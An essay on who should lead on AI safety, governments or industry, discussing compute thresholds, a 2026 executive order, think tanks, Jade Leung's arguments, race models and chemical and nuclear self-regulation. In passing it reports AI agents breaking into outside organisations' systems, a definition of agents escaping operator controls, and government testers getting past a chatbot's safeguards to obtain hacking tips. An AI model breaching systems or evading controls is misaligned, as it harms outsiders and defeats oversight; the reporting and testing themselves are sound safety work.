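# Who should lead on AI safety: governments or industry, and what role think tanks play in setting the agenda

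## What does it mean to lead on AI safety?

AI safety is the branch of research and policy that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Most of the dispute over who should lead it concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and frontier developers, the few companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Because the most capable models change over time, lawmakers look for a measurable criterion, usually the amount of computing used in training. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, covers only developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant De Mooy (2026)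 regards such thresholds as only a screen. Developers can arrange their training to stay below them, better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computing, and cheap extra training after the main run can change what a model can do without crossing any threshold.

The harms at issue are misuse, accidents and loss of human control. Misuse means that a person turns a model to a harmful end. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had shut down several potential efforts by scientists to use its Claude models for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In an accident, nobody intends the harm. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports a minor case in which Anthropic's AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) submitted 20 incomplete visa applications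 through the State Department's website during testing between May and August 2026. Loss of control begins when a system departs from its instructions and gets around the limits people set for it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives a definition that US agencies wrote in October 2026, under which a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls. If an attacker tricked the agent into the action, the agencies count it as instructed, which makes the case misuse. The line between loss of control and accidents is less clear, and the visa applications could plausibly fall on either side.

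### The jobs inside the word "lead"

Dealing with any of these harms takes several kinds of work. *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (Leung, 2019), a talk in favour of company leadership, begins by listing what a system of governance has to do: set rules, create shared information such as common benchmarks, put commitments into practice, and make sure people keep them. A slightly more detailed list is more useful, because different people often do different parts of the work.

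- Noticing a risk, ideally before it has done damage.
- Setting rules on what developers must and must not do.
- Gathering information: test results, incident reports, measurements that let an outsider compare one model with another.
- Carrying the rules out. For frontier AI this mostly happens inside the company, where engineers run the tests and build the safeguards.
- Checking compliance, which means finding out whether the company did what the rules or its own promises called for.
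- Punishing breaches, by a fine, a lawsuit or an order to withdraw the product.

One body can do several of these jobs at once. The US road safety agency crash-tests cars, analyses the data, shares them with the public and sets national standards. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) contrasts this with an AI industry that largely polices itself. In frontier AI, different bodies do these jobs. Anthropic's limited release in April 2026 of Mythos, a model notably able to find and exploit serious software flaws, did much to alert the US administration to the danger of AI-assisted hacking, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The White House then wrote a review scheme, and state legislatures passed laws on incident reporting. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), from the law firm Baker Botts,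 describes how the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, used its existing powers to open an investigation of several AI companies.

Even Leung, who wants companies to lead, grants that they cannot pass legislation and that monitoring compliance well often requires a third party. So we can't say whether governments or industry should lead without specifying which job we mean. But the jobs affect one another. Wong warns in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* that rules companies write for themselves can become industry norms, which legislators who lack technical expertise then copy into law, along with the corporate priorities behind them. Whoever sets rules first may therefore keep some influence over the other jobs.

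### From self-regulation to licensing

Institutional arrangements differ in how many of the jobs the state takes over. Under self-regulation, companies, alone or together, write the safety rules, check their own compliance and decide the consequences. A frontier developer's main instrument is its safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Lawyers and doctors also regulate themselves in many countries, with high professional standards by Wong's account. She also discusses Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what may stay on Facebook. Meta set the board up quickly, and it can rule across borders, but critics doubt its independence because Meta funds it.

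A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company, often to a government, that no statute requires. President Biden brokered several from AI companies in July and September 2023, and six companies signed a similar White House accord in September 2026, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) recounts. These commitments give the government a say in the rules but no power to punish a company merely for breaking a promise, though the Federal Trade Commission might have a case if the promise also misled consumers.

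Under co-regulation, the law divides the work between the state, which sets goals and supervises, and private bodies, which write or check the detailed rules. California took a step towards this in 2026 with laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. Under statutory regulation, the law itself sets the rules and a public authority enforces them with penalties. Licensing is a strict form of this, in which a company needs the authority's permission before it can act. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* includes licensing among the proposals for advanced AI, along with temporary and permanent pauses in development. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would bar the release of superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the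 public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

### One test under five arrangements

Suppose a developer has trained a model and wants to know, before release, whether it could help someone break into a power company's network. Testers put the model in a sealed-off environment with practice targets, have it look for flaws and write code to exploit them, and compare its score with a threshold. If the score is too high, the developer should add safeguards, restrict the model to a few trusted users or hold it back. Every arrangement for leading on AI safety can use this same procedure, but the arrangements differ in who holds the power at each step.

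| Arrangement | Who writes the test | Who runs it | Who sees the result | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The developer | The developer | The developer and anyone it chooses to tell | The developer |
| Voluntary commitment (US order of June 2026) | Federal agencies | Federal agencies, if the developer grants access | The agencies, which share it with developers "as appropriate" | The developer; the government only through other laws |
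| Co-regulation | A standards body or auditor, towards a goal in law | An approved auditor, or the developer under the auditor's eye | Developer, auditor and regulator | The developer, or the regulator after a failed audit |
| Statutory regulation | A public authority | The developer or the authority | The authority, and the public where the law says so | The authority, on grounds in the statute |
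| Licensing | The licensing authority | The developer or the authority | The authority | The authority, by withholding permission |

Anthropic's handling of Mythos in spring 2026 was close to the first row. The company gave the model to roughly 50 organisations in April and announced in June that it would extend access to about 200, and it did not need approval from a federal licensing body for either step.

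The second row follows Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text of the order, directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The same section says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. On paper, then, the government sets the test, but companies still decide whether to release their models. This arrangement emerged from a dispute over stricter oversight. Some officials had talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines,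 and a draft from May had a 90-day window. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the signing of that draft after an overnight pressure campaign by technology figures including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

The White House finished the detailed framework in August and kept it confidential, so it is hard to establish who sees the results. Neither the government nor a company has to publish a review or even disclose that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to disclose that his company had submitted its Astra model.

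The last column is even less clear. In the two months after the order, the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a two-week restricted rollout. De Mooy says the executive order gives the government no authority to force companies to hand over their models, and she suspects that the laboratories comply because resisting would be worse for them. The title of Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, uses the stronger phrase "De Facto AI Model Licensing System". That seems a fair description of the pressure on companies, but it makes the procedure sound better than it is. Licence applicants can normally read the criteria and appeal against a refusal, and De Mooy found no published criteria here.

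The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in summer 2026, would combine elements of co-regulation and statutory regulation. Developers would have to submit to independent audits and report incidents. The Secretary of Commerce could also issue an "emergency order" to suspend or restrict a model, even one used only inside the company, after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Under this emergency power, a developer could release a model unless the Secretary intervened, whereas a licensing system would require the regulator's approval first. De Mooy's proposal for the federal review is closer to the emergency power, because it would set a maximum review period after which release would be allowed by default.

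A public authority that runs the test needs qualified staff as well as a legal mandate. The US Commerce Department's testing centre, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. As of November 2026, it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Moving the test from companies to a government centre in this condition could weaken the test.

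### Where think tanks fit

A think tank is an organisation outside government and industry that produces research meant to shape policy. It mostly hopes to set the agenda, which means influencing which problems and options policymakers take seriously, as distinct from what they decide. The Atlantic Council, the Washington think tank that published *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (2026), advertises on its website reports that "shift opinions, and set agendas on public policy".

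Such research can be hard for outsiders to distinguish from an industry's own. The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimated that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions about productivity and AI adoption. The association is openly a lobby, but legislators receive its estimate in much the same form as a think tank's.

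Think tanks are best suited to noticing risks, because they don't sell models or run for election, although they do have funders. They can also draft rules for legislators to take up and gather information from public sources. They cannot pass laws, build safeguards inside a company or fine anybody. It is less clear whether they can check compliance, because that depends on access. For the cyber test, a think tank could propose a better benchmark or compare the results that companies choose to publish, but it has no right to see a classified benchmark or examine an unreleased model. In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington research and advocacy organisation, wrote to the White House to urge the release of the testing framework. The letter got press coverage, but the framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner wrote.

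### Who leads in December 2026

In the United States, frontier developers still carry out most safety measures and do much of the checking, and the accord's six signatories have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The states lead on binding rules while there is no comprehensive federal law. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) shows that industry and state legislators still disagree over the terms of such a law. In Congress, one of the FRONTIER Act's two authors is reworking the bill so that it would displace only weaker state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The EU leads by statute, through the AI Act, but the arrangement has a strong element of co-regulation because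 outside experts drafted the code of practice that fills in frontier developers' duties. Britain mainly contributes information through its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models by agreement with the companies. In China the state leads on most of the jobs, and providers of public generative AI services that could sway opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. This procedure grew out of the control of online content more than out of worry about hacking or loss of control.

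## Why might companies be better placed to lead than governments?

Jade Leung made the clearest early case for company leadership in a 2018 talk, when she was a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of an Oxford institute. She acknowledged that states have a legitimate authority that companies lack, that only states can legislate, and that they have an explicit duty to deal with shared problems that nobody else has much reason to solve. But she argued that states are ill-equipped to lead while the rules for a new technology are first taking shape. She thought the private laboratories at the front of AI research were better placed because they have the knowledge and already work worldwide. She also argued that self-interest can push those laboratories towards what the public would want.

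Her claim is mostly about who should go first. She said that companies should lead, but that they are not sufficient and their incentives can diverge from the public good. That caveat is missing from the talk's title. She hoped for a system that the private sector leads but that stays "publicly engaged and publicly accountable".

### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. It arises because legislatures have to describe the thing they want to control, and they can only describe the version that exists. Drafting and debate take time, companies need more time to comply, and by then they may be selling something different. Amending the law starts the process again. Leung adds that nobody knows exactly where AI is heading, and that a government without its own experts can't judge which possibilities to take seriously.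 It then either restricts AI early out of fear or does too little too late.

Both failures were visible in 2026. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised in October to legislate wherever necessary. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found no new regulatory power, timetable or duty on developers in his plans, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. In the United States, the nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's models came quickly, but it was blunt and looks more like the clampdown.

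Some delays, though, have political causes rather than being pacing problems. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate panel in May 2023 that regulation was essential and asked for safety tests before release and some form of licensing (Fortune, 2024). In September 2026 his company wanted to report its models' misbehaviour to the federal government and offered to propose a mechanism. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* remarks that it is rare for companies to ask for more rules and be refused. The obstacle was political, because a duty to report incidents does not go out of date when the next model appears, and Congress had more than three years after Altman's testimony to write one.

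Critics of the talk made the more basic objection that Leung had attacked a straw man, because a statute need not list what companies may build. It can set the required outcome and leave experts from industry and government to write the details, or let a company do as it likes if it can show it has taken suitable precautions. It can also make named senior managers legally responsible. The critics cited Britain's nuclear regulator as an example of good practice. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, point to European product safety law, which has worked in a similar way since the 1980s. The law requires a product to be, say, "sufficiently robust", and technical standards spell out what that means.

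An outcome-based statute would forbid the release of a model that gives serious help to someone trying to break into a power company's network. A separate standard would define the practice targets and passing score for testing this, and experts could replace the targets when models outgrew them, without going back to the legislature. This seems right, but somebody still has to write a good standard. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues thought the field lacked a robust set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and they warned that premature regulation could become rigid. Outcome-based law reduces the pacing problem to keeping the tests current, which requires people who understand the models.

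Leung also said that the laboratories escape the pacing problem altogether. They can rewrite a company policy faster than a parliament can amend a law, but their safety methods can fall behind their own products. The directors of Britain's AI Security Institute warned of this in a November 2026 letter, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their view that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They also believed, while "highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them. If so, a company that updates its rules every month has much the same problem as a slow legislature, because neither knows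 what would make the system safe.

### Can a government know enough?

Leung told her audience that governments are not especially technology-literate, which was a fair description in 2018. Britain has since shown that a government can hire the expertise if it is willing to pay for it. Its AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million, and Mint reports that many of the staff took a pay cut to join. The institute calls itself a "startup in the government", and its record supports the description fairly well. According to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Its testers got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. The institute published its findings on Mythos six days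 after Anthropic announced it.

Most governments have nothing comparable, and the British institute, however good its testers are, can't test models if others withdraw its access to them. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns* reports that the White House banned British access to the latest American models in 2026 and reversed the ban after Narayan lobbied against it.

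Companies therefore keep part of the advantage that Leung described. Their engineers watch a model during training, before any outsider sees it, and they know what they changed and why. That is a good reason to have them look for early signs of danger and build the safeguards, but not to let them judge the results. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, objected that companies can't "mark their own homework".

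### National laws and global companies

Leung's other argument about capacity concerns scale. The problems AI creates cross borders, while a national government's mandate mostly ends at its own. A multinational company already has staff, suppliers and customers in many countries, and it can apply one policy to all of them. If a developer trains its model to refuse help with biological weapons, the refusal applies to users in Nigeria and France on the same day. Governments would need a treaty, or matching laws in both countries, to require the same thing.

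But a company's policy covers only its own models. ASPI's *China may be closing the AI gates* (2026) reports that Chinese models handled more than 30 per cent of the text that US companies processed through OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests to different models, in every week from February to early July 2026. The share peaked at 46 per cent, compared with an average of 11 per cent over the previous year. A user who dislikes one developer's safeguards can evidently switch to another developer fairly easily. A national law applies only within the country's borders, but it can bind every developer there.

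Governments can also take away a company's global reach. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos, though it later lifted the controls on Fable. ASPI, an Australian policy institute, reports that Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, possibly including open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves. China had already forced Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of the AI company Manus.

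In her doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Leung (2019) modelled how states, firms and researchers deal with one another as an important technology matures, and checked the model against the history of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States. She used it to predict that the law would constrain AI firms more and more, and that the state would take greater control of AI through tools such as export controls. The order of June 2026 fits that prediction closely. The thesis is compatible with the talk, because it concerns who will gain power and the talk concerns who ought to lead at the start, but it suggests that company leadership will be temporary.

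Governments have still not solved the scale problem. An export control restricts who may use a model but does not make the model safer. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. Its guardrails would include independent checks on developers and prompt reporting of incidents, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Such an agreement would answer Leung's argument, but as of December 2026 it is still a proposal.

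### How far does self-interest go?

Leung's third proposition assumes only that companies care about profit. Badly designed regulation is expensive for them, and she gave blanket bans and export controls in biotechnology as examples. A company can lower the risk of such regulation by doing early what a sensible regulator would demand later. If the regulator wants to protect the public, self-interest will then lead the company to do roughly the same. Companies can also lose customers and staff if they ignore a backlash, and by 2018 Google, Amazon and Microsoft had all faced one from the public and their own employees over uses of AI. Finally, companies need working markets and a stable society, so one that plans for the long term has reason to prevent a catastrophe.

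The argument that companies will lead on safety to avoid regulation holds only while they expect governments to regulate. The kind of company leadership Leung describes therefore depends on a credible threat of regulation. A government that announces its preference for self-regulation, as the US administration has, weakens companies' incentive to regulate themselves.

The argument from survival has a different weakness. A developer bears the cost of delaying a model, while most of the damage from a disaster would fall on other people. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, cites such costs to outsiders, which economists call negative externalities, as a reason not to rely on self-regulation. It argues that market incentives are likely to make developers spend too little on safety, even without a race that tempts them to cut corners. It also argues that democratic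 governments should have a say in a technology that may transform society, however well the companies behave.

When the audience questioned her, Leung acknowledged that public pressure sometimes fails and that some companies care little about these problems and get away with it. She answered the complaint that laboratories are not democratic by saying that one might accept less democracy in exchange for speed and better-designed rules. She did not know what the public could do if the laboratories went wrong, and asked anyone with a solution to tell her.

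One reply to the talk defended companies more strongly than she had. On this view, a company earns its authority from the customers who freely choose its products, so a large shipping company deserves a say in port standards because many people have trusted it with their cargo. This is plausible for ports but less so for frontier AI, because a person whose hospital or power supply fails after an attack may never have chosen the model the attacker used.

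### Two precedents: DNA orders and encryption

Leung's most concrete evidence was that companies already do this kind of work. Her main example was DNA synthesis, in which companies make genetic material to order. A malicious customer could order part of a dangerous pathogen. By Leung's account, the companies began screening orders on their own initiative, and screening became US policy a couple of years after most American companies had adopted it.

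Taken at face value, the example of DNA synthesis screening shows that an industry can move before the state does. It also shows the weakness of a voluntary scheme that covers most but not all of an industry. A customer refused by one supplier can try another, so the protection depends heavily on the least careful supplier. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues still recommended that DNA synthesis companies screen for worrying sequences, as a complement to AI regulation. This suggests that the voluntary schemes had not settled the matter, though it doesn't establish how many companies were failing to screen.

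The comparison fits AI misuse well, because a bad actor can look for the developer with the weakest safeguards. It fits accidents less well, because a laboratory that properly contains its own agents prevents the harm they would have done, whatever its rivals do. Voluntary action by a few leading companies should therefore achieve more against accidents and loss of control than against misuse.

Her second example was encryption. Companies such as IBM did much of the early research that brought strong encryption to market, and their products largely became American standards and then spread abroad. The customer's interest and the public's interest mostly coincided, since the buyer of an encryption product suffers if it is weak. By contrast, a safeguard against the misuse of an AI model protects strangers, and the paying customer may find it a nuisance. Even if companies led on encryption standards,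 they faced state interference. In her thesis, which includes cryptography among its cases, Leung found that as such technologies mature, the state consistently tries to stop firms and researchers from passing knowledge and technology to overseas adversaries.

### Did Leung change her mind?

After the talk, Leung led the governance team at OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute (GovAI, *Jade Leung*). While at OpenAI, she was one of the six lead authors of *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023). The paper calls industry self-regulation "an important first step" but argues that it is unlikely to give enough protection. It recommends that governments support the writing of safety standards, require developers to register and report, and make sure they comply. For compliance, it considers an authority that could punish breaches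 and, for the riskiest models, a licence requirement.

This is at most a partial reversal, because she had originally given companies the lead only in the formative stage, and a "first step" is close to the same idea. The main difference is that in 2018 she expected others to then follow the companies' example, whereas the paper describes a state with inspectors and penalties. The paper's claims may not all be hers, since according to a note on its first page, authorship does not imply agreement with all of them.

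Her government career also suggests that she may have changed her view of who should lead, but it does not settle the question. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with a leading role in establishing the institute. She also served as the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, but kept part of the work as vice-chair. In government, she helped build the kind of public expertise she had once found missing. The announcement does not say that her view has changed.

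Someone who revisited the talk two or three years later thought its first two propositions had already weakened, because AI had become a prominent political issue, the EU had proposed a broad law, and people had a better idea of what sensible policy would look like. They also suggested asking who should lead on each issue rather than on AI governance as a whole. Companies might be best placed to help develop technical standards, for instance, but badly placed to advise on competition law. That advice is still sound in 2026. The tests remain immature, which favours the companies' engineers, but with the AI Act and several state laws in force, it is hard to argue that governments should wait for the rules to take shape.

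### Cost, small firms and China

Industry's case today relies less on expertise than on money and geopolitics. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) complains mainly about conflicting state rules. A company that sells across the United States may have to follow different definitions, deadlines and reporting forms in each state. The association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though the association's state policy manager, Kyle Sepe, had asked for a veto and warned of a "fragmented regulatory environment".

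About $561 billion of the association's estimated $600 billion in federal savings is extra tax revenue, which its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, attributes to faster adoption of AI. That revenue depends on his assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises the productivity of businesses that adopt it. If state laws barely slow adoption, most of the estimated savings disappear.

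Even a sound estimate would show only that one set of rules is cheaper than fifty, not that companies should lead. A strict federal statute could provide that one set as well as a lenient statute could. The cost argument is therefore relevant to the fight in Congress over displacing state laws, but it has little to do with whether government or industry should write the rules.

Small firms have a better-founded complaint, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company needs lawyers and paperwork whether it has twenty employees or twenty thousand. Anderljung and colleagues want any licence requirement to avoid overburdening new entrants, and they suggest subsidies for smaller organisations. The problem is smaller for frontier safety, because few small companies can afford to train a model above the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold, though broader state laws can still affect them.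 But industry leadership would not necessarily be better for small firms. Leung herself doubted that they had much influence on policymakers, who have historically listened to the big companies and their alliances.

One argument for letting companies lead is that if American rules slow American developers, Chinese ones will catch up or pull ahead. In September 2026, President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown, saying it could let China gain ground, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, assured him that this would not happen, according to Mint. Nvidia would sell developers fewer chips in a slowdown, but the competition is real. ASPI reports that a model from China's Z.ai came within a percentage point of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on a closely watched test of work by AI agents, at about a fifth of the cost.

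A costly rule that makes nobody safer is harder to defend when a rival is that close. But Chinese developers face such rules too, though the argument often assumes they don't. A roundtable summary in an official journal of China's highest court proposed keeping the most sensitive frontier models from public release or restricting them to domestic use. Two Reuters sources cited by ASPI said a major reason for Beijing's talks on restricting access was fear that someone could use Mythos against Chinese systems. Both governments have begun to treat frontier models as strategic assets, and a government that does so is unlikely to leave decisions about them to the companies that built them.

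## When does an industry police itself well?

Leung argued that a company that plans ahead has its own reasons to prevent a disaster. How much it will give up to do so depends on how much the precautions cost and how much of the damage it would have to pay for.

In a hypothetical race between two firms to release the best model, winning is worth $10 billion to either firm, and each has a 50% chance. If one firm takes proper care, for instance by testing its model for longer and delaying features it can't yet control, its chance of winning drops to 30%, which costs it $2 billion on average. But taking care also cuts the chance that its model will cause a disaster from 2% to 0.5%. The disaster would cost society $1 trillion, so the lower risk is worth $15 billion to society on average, and the firm clearly ought to take care.

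But the firm would bear only part of the 1,000. If its own loss in customers and legal damages came to 20, care would save it 1.5% of 20, or 0.3, and it would not give up 2 to save 0.3. Care becomes worthwhile for the firm only when its own share of the loss reaches about 133 (2 divided by 0.015). A court could order it to pay that much, but a firm with assets of 50 would go bankrupt first, and the victims would bear the rest.

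The rival faces the same choice. Assume the firms again have equal chances of winning if both take care, and a careless firm beats a careful one 70% of the time. Each firm's expected payoff, after subtracting its share of the damage from its own model, is as follows.

| | Rival takes care | Rival skips care |
|---|---|---|
| Firm takes care | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| Firm skips care | 6.6 | 4.6 |

Both firms would rather be careful together (4.9 each) than careless together (4.6 each). Yet whatever its rival does, a firm gains 1.7 by being careless. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies last July. The firms could escape it with an agreement under which a firm that cheats loses more than 1.7 on average. A penalty of 2 would be enough if inspectors caught every breach, but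 it would have to exceed 6.8 if they caught one in four.

### The race to the precipice

The best-known formal version of this problem is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

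A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". When e is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking, so when μ is large, a weak team can't gain much by cutting corners.

The three researchers looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. When nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, a team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if that team wins, which happens one time in n when there are n teams. Balancing the two effects gives a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is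 50% for two teams and 80% for five. More rivals make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose from being reckless.

When everybody's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. The second-placed team can overtake only by cutting its own safety below the leader's by more than the gap between them. If the leader is very safe, that gamble pays, so the leader lowers its safety until the gamble no longer does. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead settles at a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% risk of disaster. A close race is therefore the worst kind. Putting numbers into the formulas, with e at 1 and μ at 2, gives these risks of disaster:

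| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

Oddly, knowing more about capabilities usually increases the risk. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does one that learns a rival is close behind. But when enmity and μ are both low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. And when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, extra teams slightly reduce the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win in a crowded field. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 4, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

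The teams lose by racing, too. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and gives a formula for each team's expected gain. For two teams with public capabilities in the table above, that gain is about 0.29 each, compared with 0.5 if both were fully safe. In the invented example, the firm skimped on safety mainly because others would bear most of the damage. In the race model, nobody can push the damage onto outsiders, and a disaster wipes out everything the winner had hoped for, but the teams still skimp because they fear losing. Heavier liability would help when firms skimp because others bear the damage, but it might leave much of the skimping that comes from fear of losing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates these two motives in a newer model and adds a third reason to hurry, which is that firms care less about losses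 in the distant future.

Armstrong and his co-authors called their model simple, which matters when applying it to real companies. In the model, the race happens once, has one winner, and only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice, a developer in fourth place can also release a dangerous model. The model also has no customers, journalists or inspectors to catch teams cutting corners. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) relaxes some of these assumptions. Its race has many rounds, and a team that ignores safety moves faster but risks being exposed and losing its market for that round. If exposure is likely enough, safety can be the better strategy.

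The result about knowledge looks especially fragile. The literature summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. That is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and his co-authors found, probably because their teams choose only once and can't respond to each other. In a long race, a firm can hold back as long as its rival does, but only if it can see what the rival is doing. Frontier developers release new models every few months and watch one another closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to their situation. The result about the number of teams has held up better. According to the same summary, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) show that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts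 the firms towards speed.

### A promise without penalties

These models predict that voluntary codes will fail unless somebody checks compliance and punishes violations. The chemical industry is a good test. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By the end of the decade, the US industry's trade association had introduced Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, plant safety and dealings with neighbours, which every member had to adopt. But members reported their own progress. In the early years, no outsider had to check the reports, and the association was not known for expelling members who fell short.

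King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. US plants had to report their toxic releases to the federal government, so they could compare each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Firms that polluted more relative to their sector were more likely to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members.

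Firms chose whether to join, so this was not an experiment, and non-members may have copied some of the members' methods. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for initial differences between members and non-members. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. In a companion paper, however, they found that membership reduced industrial accidents by about 69%.

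Who gets hurt could explain both findings. An explosion kills the company's own workers and destroys its own plant, while pollution spreads to the neighbours. Firms seem to have used the programme to get better at preventing the harm they would have paid for anyway. If AI companies behave similarly, we should expect their voluntary efforts to work better against the theft of their own models than against attacks on outsiders, such as hospitals.

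Responsible Care may still have benefited its members. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one chemical firm tended to lower other firms' share prices, but less so after the programme began. Investors apparently gave the industry credit for a code that had not made it cleaner. A voluntary code can thus reduce the outside pressure on firms to improve.

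### Inspectors with a regulator behind them

The US nuclear industry policed itself better. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and within the year the utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees (1994) studied INPO through interviews and documents. The title refers to the utilities' dependence on one another. After a second accident, neither the public nor the regulator would care which utility was to blame, and all of them might lose their reactors.

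INPO sent teams to inspect every nuclear plant, usually every year or two. The teams included experienced staff on loan from other utilities. INPO graded each plant and revealed the grades at a yearly meeting of the chief executives, where the head of a badly run utility had to face colleagues whose business he was endangering. The industry's mutual insurer also took an interest in the results. Emergency automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from around seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s.

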